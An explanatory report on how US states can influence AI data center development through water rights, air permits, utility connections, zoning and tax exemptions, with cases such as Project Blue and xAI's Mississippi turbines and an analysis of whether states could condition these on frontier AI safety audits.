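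The combined figures overstate what opponents have prevented, since many delayed projects will still go ahead and developers can propose blocked ones elsewhere. The dollar values are also hard to convert into capacity. If they include chips, at roughly $4 billion per 100 megawatts, $156 billion represents about 4 gigawatts. If they cover only buildings and electrical equipment, it could represent three or four times as much. Either amount is significant compared with the 30 gigawatts of data center growth that PJM expects by 2030, but local opposition has not stopped the industry from growing.

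One willing county can offset many refusals. In spring 2026 the commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre data center campus, more than twice the area of Manhattan, despite local protests.

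## What can water and air permits do?

A developer that finds a willing county still has to cool its computers, often with water, and needs an air permit if it plans to burn gas for power. Water limits usually change a data center's design but seldom stop it from being built, because the developer can cool with outside air instead, though this uses more electricity. Getting an air permit can delay an on-site gas plant by a year or more. This delay matters because developers build such plants mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

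### Who has a right to water

Eastern states follow riparian law, which lets anyone who owns land along a river make reasonable use of its water, as long as the neighbors can too. Most of these states now require a permit for large withdrawals. Georgia, for example, requires one for withdrawals averaging more than 100,000 gallons a day.

Western states follow prior appropriation. The first person to put water to a beneficial use gets a senior right to that amount, and in a drought the newest users lose their water first. Many western rivers have no unclaimed water left, so a newcomer has to buy an older right, usually from a farmer, and ask the state to approve the new use.

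Groundwater has separate rules. Texas landowners can pump most of the water under their land, subject to local districts. Arizona restricts new pumping in its Active Management Areas, but people already pumping when the restrictions began kept their rights and can sell many of them. At the end of 2024, the state made the Willcox basin one of these areas because falling water levels had dried up wells and sinking ground threatened roads, according to the Arizona Department of Water Resources' *2025 ADWR Annual Report* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceX now wants to build a $50 billion AI campus near Willcox, and the plan faces questions about water and power before a hearing on December 9, according to Migoya's *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center* (2026).

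Officials in western states can usually refuse a new water right that would harm the public interest. That test generally concerns water, so a state might not be able to use it to address fears about AI. Idaho's legislature made the limit explicit in 2003, when it restricted the test to a project's effects on the public water resource.

The dormant Commerce Clause also limits how far a state can keep water for itself. In *Sporhase v. Nebraska* (1982), two landowners used a Nebraska well to irrigate adjoining fields in Nebraska and Colorado. Nebraska granted export permits only if the other state allowed exports to Nebraska, and Colorado did not. The Supreme Court held that groundwater is an article of interstate commerce and struck down the reciprocity rule, which did little to conserve water. It accepted Nebraska's other conditions, such as a requirement that exports be consistent with conservation,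 and agreed that a state may favor its own residents somewhat in a severe shortage.

A data center uses its water on site, so *Sporhase* would rarely apply to it directly. As with a construction halt, a state should be able to limit water use by all large users, but it probably could not exempt data centers that serve its own residents.

Many data centers never apply for a water right because they buy water from a city that already has one. A city supplier normally has to serve customers inside its territory on reasonable terms, much as an electric utility does, but it can often refuse to extend its pipes beyond that territory.

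State legislatures have done less. WilmerHale found in March 2026 that states were mostly turning to disclosure and cost recovery. Minnesota requires data centers to report how much water they expect to use and where it will come from, while California's governor vetoed a reporting bill.

### How much water data centers use

National totals for data center water use are estimates because many companies do not publish figures for each site. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, about 0.1% of what public water systems supply. Generating their electricity consumed about 211 billion gallons more, including evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs.

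Data centers can use a much larger share of a town's water than of the nation's. Google's data centers in the small city of The Dalles, Oregon, used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water. Its site in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about a billion gallons in 2024. A town with a supply problem therefore has a good reason to refuse a data center, even though the industry's national use is small.

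### Trading water for electricity

Almost all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. An evaporative cooling system removes that heat by evaporating about 1.5 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. A closed loop recirculates the same water past the computers but must still release the heat. If it does so through radiators and fans, known as dry cooling, the site consumes almost no water but uses more electricity, especially on hot days.

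Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that with evaporative cooling, cooling and other overhead add 15% to the computers' power use, and with dry cooling they add 30%. The table uses the electricity prices from the earlier tariff example and assumes that evaporation removes all the computers' heat all year. Real sites often use less water because they can rely on outside air in cool weather.

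| | Evaporative | Dry, same grid supply | Dry, larger grid supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power from the grid | 100 MW | 100 MW | 113 MW |
| Power left for computing | 87 MW | 77 MW | 87 MW |
| Water evaporated per year | 300 million gallons | Almost none | Almost none |
| Electricity bill per year | $65 million | $65 million | $73 million |

If the utility can supply another 13 megawatts, dry cooling costs about $8 million a year more, around 1% of what the developer spends each year on equipment. Otherwise, the site loses about 12% of its computing power, and the developer would buy fewer chips for it or put some of them elsewhere. Neither the added cost nor the lost computing power would normally make the developer abandon the project. Generating the extra power would evaporate about 20 million gallons of water a year at a typical gas plant, far less than the site saves.

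On the same figures, evaporative cooling is cheaper than dry cooling, which is why developers prefer it when they can get the water. Dry cooling saves about 930 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons) but costs an extra $8 million, so water would have to cost about $9,000 an acre-foot before dry cooling became cheaper. Tucson planned to charge one large data center about $750 an acre-foot on top of its ordinary rates. A charge of that size raises money but doesn't lead the developer to change the cooling design, as refusing to supply the water would do immediately.

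Water permits are likely to matter even less as cooling designs change. Many AI chips are now cooled by liquid piped directly to them, and that liquid can run warm enough for outside air to cool it for much of the year.

### Project Blue

Project Blue, which Tucson planned to charge, was a complex of up to ten data centers that Beale Infrastructure wanted to build on 290 acres outside the city. In June 2025 Pima County rezoned the land and agreed to sell it. According to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue*, Beale planned to cool the first phase with drinking water for less than two years, then switch to reclaimed wastewater. At full size, the project's two sites would have used about 1,910 acre-feet a year, or 6% of the city's reclaimed supply. Beale promised to build the pipeline for the reclaimed water and to replace all the water the project used.

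Tucson would supply the water only if it first annexed the land. After weeks of public opposition over water and energy, the city council voted unanimously in August against annexation. It also began requiring large water users to apply and show how they will conserve. Previously, a company with zoning approval could take almost unlimited water from the city system, according to AZ Luminaria (2025).

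Project Blue survived the vote, though many observers thought it was dead. The county's sale and rezoning still stood, and only Beale could invoke the clause that made the sale depend on annexation. Six weeks after the vote, Beale announced an air-cooled, closed-loop design. Council member Paul Cunningham told KGUN 9 that after the city refused the water, "all of a sudden they had air-cooling technology". The new design needed no more electricity than the old one, but Beale conceded in a letter quoted by the Arizona Daily Star that "less energy is made available for computing".

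The project apparently lost its main customer because of the switch. Three unnamed sources told the Arizona Daily Star that Amazon Web Services, the planned operator, had left because its operations were incompatible with air cooling, and that Beale was negotiating with Meta. Beale would not confirm this. State regulators still approved the project's power agreement by four votes to one in December 2025, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025).

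Beale still needed some water, and it used Arizona's older groundwater rights to get it. A company linked to the project had acquired rights that predate the state's pumping limits, and by May 2026 the state had approved two wells for it on the site. The state checked that the rights were valid and that the wells would not harm neighboring wells, but it had no authority to consider whether the data center was a good idea. Arizona's rule that a developer must prove a 100-year water supply did not apply, because it covers housing subdivisions.

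The wells can supply up to 96.5 acre-feet a year, but Beale expects to use only 17 to 22, mostly for kitchens, bathrooms and similar needs, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Filling the cooling loop would take another one to three million gallons, and Beale may replace that water every five to ten years. The new estimate is about 1% of the original, although the original also covered a second site. In Georgia, a site using this little water would not need a state withdrawal permit.

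In May 2026, the city interfered with the project again. It found that a contractor was trucking city water to the site to control dust, and it revoked the contractor's meter. The county cited the contractor for dust violations, and some work stopped temporarily.

By December the developer had drilled its wells, and it said the first phase could be finished by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). A year earlier it had expected to start operating in 2027. It is hard to say how much of that delay came from the water dispute. Tucson kept its drinking and reclaimed water out of the project, as many residents wanted, except for what the contractor trucked in, but it did not prevent the data center.

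### How air permits work

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on how much of certain pollutants the air may contain. Each state writes a plan for meeting those limits and issues most of the air permits. Once the EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it too.

A data center that takes its power from the grid usually needs air permits only for its backup diesel generators. These permits often limit how many hours the generators may run. A site that burns gas all day is a much larger source of pollution and may need a major-source construction permit before work begins.

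In areas where the air meets federal standards, the threshold for most gas turbines is the potential to emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year. As the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) explains, an applicant above the threshold must show through modeling that the plant will not raise pollution above those standards. The applicant must also install the best available pollution controls. In areas that already exceed the standards, the threshold is lower and the applicant must usually obtain offsetting reductions from other polluters.

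The civil rights group says in its complaint against Musk's AI company xAI that 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts could emit more than 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. At that rate, four turbines producing about 73 megawatts would emit enough to require a major-source permit.

A common control device uses ammonia and a catalyst to remove most of the nitrogen oxides. If it removed 90%, the same 27 turbines would emit about 170 tons. If its other emissions were also low enough, the developer could then avoid the major-source review by accepting a binding limit below 250 tons. It would still need an ordinary state permit. As with water, a developer with money can often satisfy the regulator by changing its equipment.

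The Clean Air Act lets states set stricter limits for stationary sources than the federal ones, but not weaker ones. In *Alaska v. EPA* (2004), the Supreme Court let the EPA stop construction at a zinc mine because Alaska had approved inadequate controls. The Act also requires a public hearing on a major plant, where people can raise alternatives and "other appropriate considerations". That gives a state some room to ask whether a gas plant is the right choice. It would be a weak basis for judging an AI model, because the model's safety doesn't affect the turbines' emissions.

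### The xAI turbines

xAI built its first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, faster than the grid could supply it, and brought in gas turbines to make up the difference. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 in the spring of 2025. County officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that did not need a permit. In July they approved a permit for 15, after xAI had been using turbines there for about a year.

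For its next data center, Colossus 2, xAI put the power plant a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines would be exempt because each sat on a trailer and would stay less than 12 months. xAI installed the 27 turbines between August and December.

The trailers mattered because the Clean Air Act treats mobile engines differently from power plants. Mobile and other "nonroad" engines don't need a construction permit, and the Act largely stops states from setting emission standards for them. If a developer could get a power plant classified as a set of mobile engines by leaving it on wheels, states would lose much of their authority over it. In January 2026 the EPA rejected the idea that large gas turbines can avoid permits as nonroad engines.

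The NAACP and its Mississippi branch notified xAI, the state and the EPA in February 2026 that they intended to sue. They sued 60 days later, as soon as the Act allowed. They want a court to shut the plant until xAI has permits and pollution controls. They also want civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

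The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. A single violation lasting a year could cost up to $45 million. If each turbine counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. Courts often impose much less than the maximum. SpaceX, which now owns xAI and was worth more than $2 trillion in June, could afford even $1.2 billion, and losing 495 megawatts would probably hurt it more.

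On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that the state had told xAI it did not need a permit, but ruled that the state's opinion did not bind the court. Mississippi's plan adopts the federal rules, under which the plant is not a mobile source. A state can therefore use an air permit to slow an AI developer, but it cannot reliably protect a developer by deciding that no permit is needed.

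The ruling came after the plant had been operating for more than a year. The NAACP had asked the court in May to halt the pollution while the case continued, but the court appears not to have decided that request by early December. The NAACP's lawyers say xAI added turbines after receiving their notice, and now estimate that the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A developer with a cooperative regulator can evidently build and run a plant before a dispute over its permit is resolved.

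### The Justice Department steps in

In June 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit and have it dismissed. Its filing, *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), argues that the NAACP threatens national security by trying to cut off power for AI that supports military operations. It also argues that a private group should not be able to continue the suit when the government objects, because any penalties would go to the US Treasury and the Constitution gives the president the power to enforce federal law. A department statement added that permits were Mississippi's responsibility and that the state had "decided no permit was required", according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (2026).

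The Clean Air Act lets the EPA intervene in a private suit at any time. The dispute is over whether the right to intervene includes a right to end the case. The department relied partly on *Polansky* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let the government dismiss a private fraud suit after joining it. But the law in that case lets people sue in the government's name and expressly gives the government the power to dismiss those suits, which the Clean Air Act does not.

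On October 19 Brown let the government join the case but not dismiss it. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Act that would allow the government to do so, as quoted in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP. In her later ruling, Brown added that citizens who sue under the Act do so in their own names and seek penalties that redress harm to themselves, so they are not exercising the president's power.

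The government has kept trying to end the suit. It had appealed in September, before Brown ruled, and the appeals court refused to pause the case. Days after losing, the government filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that the government can end the suit, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

The outcome matters to states because the Act counts a state as a "person," which allows it to bring a citizen suit. Tennessee cannot refuse a permit for turbines in Mississippi, even if their pollution reaches Tennessee residents, but it could sue if the plant broke federal rules. If the Justice Department's argument succeeded on appeal, the administration could probably end that suit too. A state could still enforce its own air rules against plants inside its borders.

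### What officials can require, and for how long

| Permission | What officials can require | How long a refusal lasts |
|---|---|---|
| City water service | Payment for pipes, use of reclaimed water, limits on volume | Until the city changes its mind or the developer no longer needs the water |
| State water right or well permit | Limits on volume and location, proof that other users will not suffer | Indefinitely where no water is left to claim, unless the developer buys an older right |
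| Air permit for a large gas plant | Pollution controls, emission limits, monitoring | Until the developer proposes a plant that meets the rules |
| Air permit for backup generators | Cleaner engines, limits on running hours | Usually until the developer changes the engines or hours |

The Clean Air Act gives an agency a year to decide on a complete application for a major source. Preparing the application takes more time, and opponents can appeal a permit once the agency grants it. An agency can refuse a permit only on the basis of the air rules, so it cannot keep rejecting a plant that meets them.

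Air permits give a state the most influence over a developer when the grid has no spare capacity. A developer that can connect to the grid within a few months has little need for gas turbines, so refusing to permit them would barely affect it. If the utility has told the developer to wait five years, turbines may be the only way to open sooner, and the air agency then decides how soon the data center can run and how much the developer must spend on pollution controls.

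## Can a state make AI safety a condition of power, permits or tax breaks?

Construction bans, water limits and air permits affect how much computing capacity a state gets and how soon. They give a developer no reason to test its models more carefully. To influence testing, a state would have to attach a condition about AI to something the developer needs. Without a federal preemption law, it could probably attach one to a tax exemption. It would have more trouble with a power connection or a building permit, because the agencies that grant them are normally allowed to consider only electricity or land use. If Congress preempted state safety audits, a condition requiring an audit would probably fail too, whatever the state offered in return.

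Suppose a state offers data centers of 50 megawatts or more a power connection, a building permit or a sales tax exemption, on the condition that any company training a frontier model there has passed an outside safety audit in the past year. The auditor would check whether the developer's safety framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it. Illinois already requires outside audits, so a state could accept the Illinois audit instead of designing its own. Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million for repeat violations, while violating this condition would put a whole data center at risk.

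### What a utility commission may consider

Many commissions must by law serve the "public interest", and preventing an AI catastrophe is plainly in the public interest. The NAACP and other civil rights groups made a similar argument in 1972, when they asked the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, to require affirmative action programs at the electricity and gas companies it regulated and to take complaints from people who had suffered discrimination. The commission replied that its job was economic regulation and that it had no jurisdiction over hiring.

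In *NAACP v. FPC* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the commission could not issue such a rule. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that a duty to serve the public interest does not let a regulator pursue every goal that would benefit the public. "Public interest" takes its meaning from the purposes of the statute that uses it, and Congress had passed the commission's statutes mainly to secure plentiful electricity and gas at reasonable prices.

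The Court did leave the commission a narrower power over discrimination. A company that owes back pay after losing a discrimination case has paid twice for the same work, so the commission should keep the extra cost out of customers' rates, but only if a court or another agency has quantified it. Justice Lewis Powell added that nobody could reliably measure what a utility lost through boycotts or demoralized workers.

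A footnote explains why the Federal Communications Commission could regulate hiring but the power commission could not. Broadcasters had to offer programs that reflected the tastes and views of minority groups, and a station's staff affected what it broadcast. Nobody had argued that fair hiring was similarly necessary for producing cheap electricity.

The decision interprets federal statutes and does not bind state commissions. But a state commission usually has only the powers that its legislature or constitution gives it, and a state court would probably ask the same question about purpose. The audit would be harder to defend than the hiring rule was, because a utility's discrimination can raise its own costs, while a customer's unsafe model normally has no effect on electricity rates.

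A commission could still impose some requirements related to electricity. Training a large model can make a site's power use rise and fall sharply within seconds, which can disturb the grid, so the commission could require equipment that smooths those swings. If it feared that a developer might collapse after an accident and leave other customers paying for unused lines, it could require a larger deposit. Neither concern would justify testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

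The legislature could supply the missing authority. Stewart wrote that Congress "clearly could" have told the power commission to fight discrimination, and a state legislature could likewise tell its commission to require AI audits. ION Analytics' *Data Center Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a state law from April that could be extended to do this. Under that law, a large new customer can get power only through a commission-approved contract supported by a "no harm test". Lawmakers could add an audit certificate to the documents required for such a contract. The commission's staff, few of whom know how to evaluate an AI model, would then only have to check that the certificate exists. But a statute of this kind would be easy to challenge under a federal preemption law because it would state its AI safety purpose openly.

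### What a land-use permit may demand

Property owners have long complained that governments use permits to get things they would otherwise have to pay for. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a family could build a house by the sea only if it let the public walk across its beach. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), an Oregon city wanted part of a store owner's land for flood control and a path in exchange for a permit. The Supreme Court ruled for both owners and set two requirements. A condition must have an "essential nexus", or real connection, to the government's interest in land use, and be roughly proportional to the project's effects. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court extended both requirements to demands for money.

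A state can't avoid the *Nollan* and *Dolan* test by writing its audit condition into a statute. In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the test applies to fees elected lawmakers set for everyone, as well as to conditions officials impose case by case. California's courts had applied it only to the latter. The California county had charged George Sheetz a $23,420 traffic fee to put a small prefabricated house on his land. It took the amount from a schedule without estimating how much traffic his house would add. The Court did not decide whether the fee was lawful.

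Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave the example of a planning commission that refuses a building permit unless the owner hosts the commission's holiday party in her backyard. A developer would see the audit in much the same way. A data center makes the same noise and uses the same amount of water whether or not the models inside it are safe, so the audit does nothing about the building's effects on its neighbors.

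The state could reasonably reply that, under *Nollan*, a government that may refuse a permit for a legitimate purpose may also attach a condition that serves the same purpose. If a state legislature may refuse data centers because of AI risk, requiring an audit that reduces the risk is a milder way to pursue the same goal, and the audit costs little compared with the building. This argument is weaker for a town, because its zoning power covers only land use. It might fail even for a state, because *Sheetz* repeatedly refers to "land-use interests", which a court might read as excluding AI safety.

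The state might not have to win that argument. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, pointed out that the test applies only to conditions that would be compensable takings if the government imposed them directly. Unlike seizing a strip of beach, ordering a company to hire an auditor normally isn't a taking, and governments order financial audits all the time. A developer's best answer would be that the auditor needs to see its trade secrets, which can count as property. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court let the government require a pesticide maker to disclose such secrets in return for permission to sell its product.

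WilmerHale expects such claims to succeed only on extraordinary facts, and thinks they are most likely when a state applies new rules to existing data centers. The firm also describes a "creative" free speech argument, in which a developer compares data centers to cable operators because chatbot conversations pass through them. A developer might raise a more ordinary compelled speech objection to an audit condition that forced it to publish its safety plans.

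Ordinary zoning law is probably the bigger obstacle. Courts in many states say that zoning regulates how land is used, not who uses it. A town can approve a data center and limit its noise, but it would struggle to defend a permit that depended on which AI company rented the space. Permits also normally stay with the land when the owner sells.

### What states give up in tax exemptions

A legislature has much more freedom with tax breaks, because nobody has a constitutional right to a tax exemption. Most states charge sales tax on equipment but exempt the servers and cooling systems in large data centers, often for years after construction (Fortune, 2026). *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026) reports that about 38 to 40 states have sales and use tax exemptions.

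These exemptions have cost far more than states expected. The figures below come from Bloomberg Government for Virginia and Texas, TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions* for Ohio, and AutoInformed's summary of a report by Good Jobs First, a group that wants to end the exemptions, for Georgia.

| State | Cost of the exemption | Earlier estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $2.5 billion (fiscal 2026, projected) | About $330 million for the same year |
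| Virginia | $1.6 billion (fiscal 2025) | About $100 million a year |
| Ohio | $1.6 billion | $136 million |
| Texas | Over $1 billion (fiscal 2025) | $130 million |

The national total is unknown, partly because 14 states do not report what they lose, according to News From The States.

TechRadar reports that losing a tax exemption could raise a data center's equipment costs by 7% or more. Building and equipping a 100-megawatt site costs roughly $4 billion. If $3 billion of that were spent on exempt equipment, a 7% exemption would be worth about $210 million, or 70 times the largest Illinois fine. The developer would need the exemption again whenever it replaced its chips. An audit would cost a tiny fraction of the exemption's value, so a developer that had already chosen the site would almost certainly pay for one.

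States already attach conditions to data center tax breaks, but those conditions don't concern AI. Mississippi requires an investment of at least $20 million and 20 new jobs for its income and franchise tax breaks, according to BDO's *Sales Tax Incentives for Data Centers*. Newer proposals would require more. A Colorado bill described by Westword would have required a $250 million investment, an energy-efficiency certification and careful water management. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *States Target Data Center Tax Breaks With Rollbacks, Guardrails* counted at least 27 bills in 14 states that would end the incentives or tighten their rules on energy, water and construction.

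States have done poorly at checking whether companies meet even simple conditions. By July, Texas had audited only 20 of the 138 data centers that qualified for its exemption, and six of the 20 were out of compliance, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*. Counting jobs is much easier than judging whether a developer has tested a model properly. A state that relied on outside auditors would still need someone who could tell a serious audit from a superficial one.

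The exemptions may also disappear before any state uses them this way. Ohio, Illinois and Arizona ended or paused theirs in the summer of 2026. Washington's governor wants to end the state's last exemption for new data centers. Virginia kept its exemption but added a tax on the electricity that data centers use, the first statewide tax of its kind, according to *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026). A state that repeals its exemption saves money but can no longer offer the exemption in exchange for an audit.

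### When spending counts as regulation

A federal preemption law would make the tax condition much more vulnerable. The closest cases come from labor law, where federal law displaces most state regulation. Wisconsin refused to buy from any company that had broken the National Labor Relations Act three times in five years. In 1982 it stopped doing business with Gould Inc. over violations at divisions outside Wisconsin that Gould no longer owned. Wisconsin said it was only choosing how to spend its own money.

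In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously called that "a distinction without a difference". Wisconsin admitted that it wanted to deter labor violations, which was already a federal board's job. Justice Harry Blackmun, who had argued in *Pacific Gas* that a state's motive was irrelevant, wrote that the purchasing ban was "tantamount to regulation". Four other states had passed similar laws, and he worried that each new one would weaken the board's control over enforcement.

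In 1993 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the state in a case usually called *Boston Harbor*, again in an opinion by Blackmun. A court had ordered a Massachusetts agency to clean up the harbor, a project expected to cost $6.1 billion over 10 years, and had made no allowance for delays caused by strikes. The agency required every contractor to accept an agreement in which the construction unions promised not to strike for 10 years. Nonunion contractors argued that federal labor law preempted this requirement. The Supreme Court disagreed because the agency owned the project and had acted as a private owner might. It wanted the work done quickly and cheaply, and its requirement covered only that job.

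A tax exemption is closer to the grants in *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008). In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down parts of a California law that barred employers from using state grants and program funds to promote or oppose unions. California argued that employers could still say what they liked with their own money. The Court answered that employers would have to keep elaborate records to prove which money they had used, and that they risked lawsuits and triple payments if they got it wrong. It added that a state may not use spending restrictions to regulate indirectly what it cannot regulate directly.

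The audit condition would apply to every large data center in the state, and its purpose would be to change how companies develop AI. It therefore resembles Wisconsin's ban and California's grant rule much more than a labor agreement for one construction project. If the FRONTIER Act or a similar law barred states from requiring audits, a court would probably treat the tax condition as an audit requirement.

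The state could reply that a developer may skip the audit and pay the normal tax. But Gould could also have given up its Wisconsin state contracts, worth only a little over $10,000, and the Supreme Court still held Wisconsin's law preempted. The outcome would depend partly on whether a court saw the exemption as a subsidy. The National Taxpayers Union, which opposes repeal, argues that exempting business equipment is ordinary tax treatment, not a subsidy. If a court agreed, taxing only the developers that refused an audit would look like a fine.

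A better argument for the state is that the FRONTIER Act is narrower than federal labor law, which covers a very wide range of conduct and has a national board to enforce it. The Act would preempt new duties on only three subjects, so a tax condition on something else might survive. *Gould* also left room for state spending rules on matters of only "peripheral concern" to the federal statute.

### The state as a customer

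A state agency that buys a chatbot to answer questions about welfare benefits could require the seller to show that the model passed an audit. A careful private buyer might ask for the same thing, and the FRONTIER Act would preserve states' control over their own purchasing. *Boston Harbor* protects this kind of condition best when it concerns the product the state is buying. A ban on buying anything from a company whose other models had failed an audit would look like Wisconsin's list. State contracts are also a small part of a global AI company's business, so even a lawful purchasing rule might not change how the company trains its models.

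A state could also act as a landlord, leasing public land for a data center and putting an audit clause in the lease. The Court said in *Boston Harbor* that a state that owns and manages property has to deal with private companies in the market, and that doing so isn't in itself regulation. But private landlords don't usually inspect their tenants' AI models, so a court might suspect that the state was setting policy.

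### Agreements with communities

Developers often make promises to a town in return for its support. For example, Beale offered Tucson a pipeline and replacement water for Project Blue. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to cover the cost of its electricity, replace more water than it uses and stop asking for local property tax breaks. Indiana now requires certain data center users to sign an agreement with local officials before they can use their tax exemption certificate, according to ION Analytics. These deals usually concern money, water, noise and jobs.

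A private neighborhood group could ask a developer to sign an agreement requiring an annual safety audit, even if federal law barred the state from demanding one. Preemption limits governments, and as Blackmun wrote in *Boston Harbor*, "the Supremacy Clause does not require preemption of private conduct". But if the town refused a permit until the developer signed, the town would be imposing the condition itself.

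Such a group would have to want an audit more than a quieter cooling system or a payment to the local school, which seems unlikely in most places. It also might not know which company to ask. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reports that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with existing or planned data centers had signed nondisclosure agreements. The institute wants states to ban these agreements and make developers name every company involved, including the end users.

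### No state has tried it

No state appears to have enacted or proposed a law that makes approval of a data center depend on how its users develop AI. Illinois passed its AI safety bill but not its data center bill, the POWER Act, in the same session, according to Axios' *Illinois regulates AI safety but not data centers* (2026). California already had an AI safety law, SB 53, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven data center bills in September 2026. Those bills aim to make the industry cover its own costs, according to LAist's *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026), and CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities* (2026) reports that they cover electricity, land and water.

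Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, says he wants the most comprehensive data center regulations in the country. His plan covers electricity costs, water, clean energy and secrecy but, as Robinson describes it, not AI models.

AI Now argues in *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* that regulation of AI and regulation of data centers belong together, so that data centers do not serve "technology that harms people". But its list of measures for states deals mainly with moratoria, disclosure, taxes and energy, probably because the two kinds of regulation have different supporters. Residents worried about their electricity bills can get a law on electricity bills, and adding an AI audit to it would attract new opponents and make the law harder to defend in court.

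### The company on the permit is often not the developer

Meta, Google and xAI run many of their own data centers. At OpenAI's large site in Abilene, Texas, by contrast, Lancium developed the campus, Crusoe built the data center, and Oracle operates the computers that OpenAI uses to train and run models. OpenAI could depend completely on the site without having applied for the permit, signed the power contract or bought the chips.

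State laws usually deal with the companies that own or run the data center, which may not be the ones that develop the AI. Mississippi's tax break requires a business to "own or operate" the data center. A 2026 Kentucky bill, *An Act relating to data centers*, uses nearly the same words to define the customer in a power contract with a city utility. If a state required that customer to pass an AI safety audit, a landlord that trains no models would have nothing to audit.

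The state could instead make the owner responsible for its tenants. The owner would promise not to let anyone train a frontier model on the site without a current audit. It would require the same promise from the cloud company in their lease, and the cloud company would require it from the developer in their contract. To enforce the promise, the cloud company would need to know which customers are training frontier models, but it usually promises not to look at their data.

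A cloud company could make a fair guess about whether a customer is training a model covered by state safety laws without inspecting the customer's work. California, New York and Illinois apply their laws to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a customer rents 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform 2 × 10^19 a second and would reach the threshold in about 58 days. The cloud company knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, so it could ask any customer near that level for an audit certificate. Some of these requests would go to companies that aren't training anything, because a customer that only runs finished models can use as many chips.

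Timing is another problem for permits and power connections. A developer needs them before it builds, perhaps two years before it trains the first model at the site, so an audit at that point would examine older models. A state could require a new audit every year, but a missed audit would be hard to penalize. Cutting off the power would also cut off every other customer in the building, and revoking a permit from an owner that has spent billions of dollars would lead to a fight over vested rights. A state could more easily suspend a tax exemption for a year and restore it later.

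A state might do better with a condition that the owner can meet, such as securing the building and its computers against theft of model weights. The owner controls the doors and the staff, an inspector can check them, and the rule has an obvious connection to the site. Security also isn't one of the three subjects that the FRONTIER Act would reserve, although a developer could still argue that the condition conflicts with federal policy. The condition would make a dangerous model harder to steal, but wouldn't reduce the risk from the developer's own use of it.

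## Can AI developers or the federal government get around a state's refusal?

A developer can usually get around one state's refusal by building in another state or abroad, generating its own power, or getting more out of the computers it already has. The delay ranges from almost nothing to about two years, depending mainly on whether the developer has another site with power. The federal government has fewer ways to override a state than its emergency statutes might suggest, although Congress could give it another.

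### Where the largest sites are

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks large AI data centers through satellite images and permits. In late November 2026 it was tracking 99 sites, most of them in the United States, with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power (the power available to the computers). Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50% to that figure. Texas has the most sites with 15, followed by Ohio and Virginia with seven each.

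The table shows some of the largest sites, using Epoch AI's November figures and, where those are missing, a September copy of its records published by Globaia (2026).

| Site | State | Owner of the chips | Main users | IT power now | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceX (xAI) | SpaceX, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) |
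| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | Little more |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 854 MW (2027) |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft and OpenAI | 369 MW | 2,263 MW (2028) |
| Hyperion | Louisiana | Meta | Meta | None | 2,064 MW (2029) |
| Stargate New Mexico | New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | None | 1,750 MW (2028) |
| Stargate Shackelford | Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | None | 1,400 MW (2028) |

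According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the true figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about 80% of the time.

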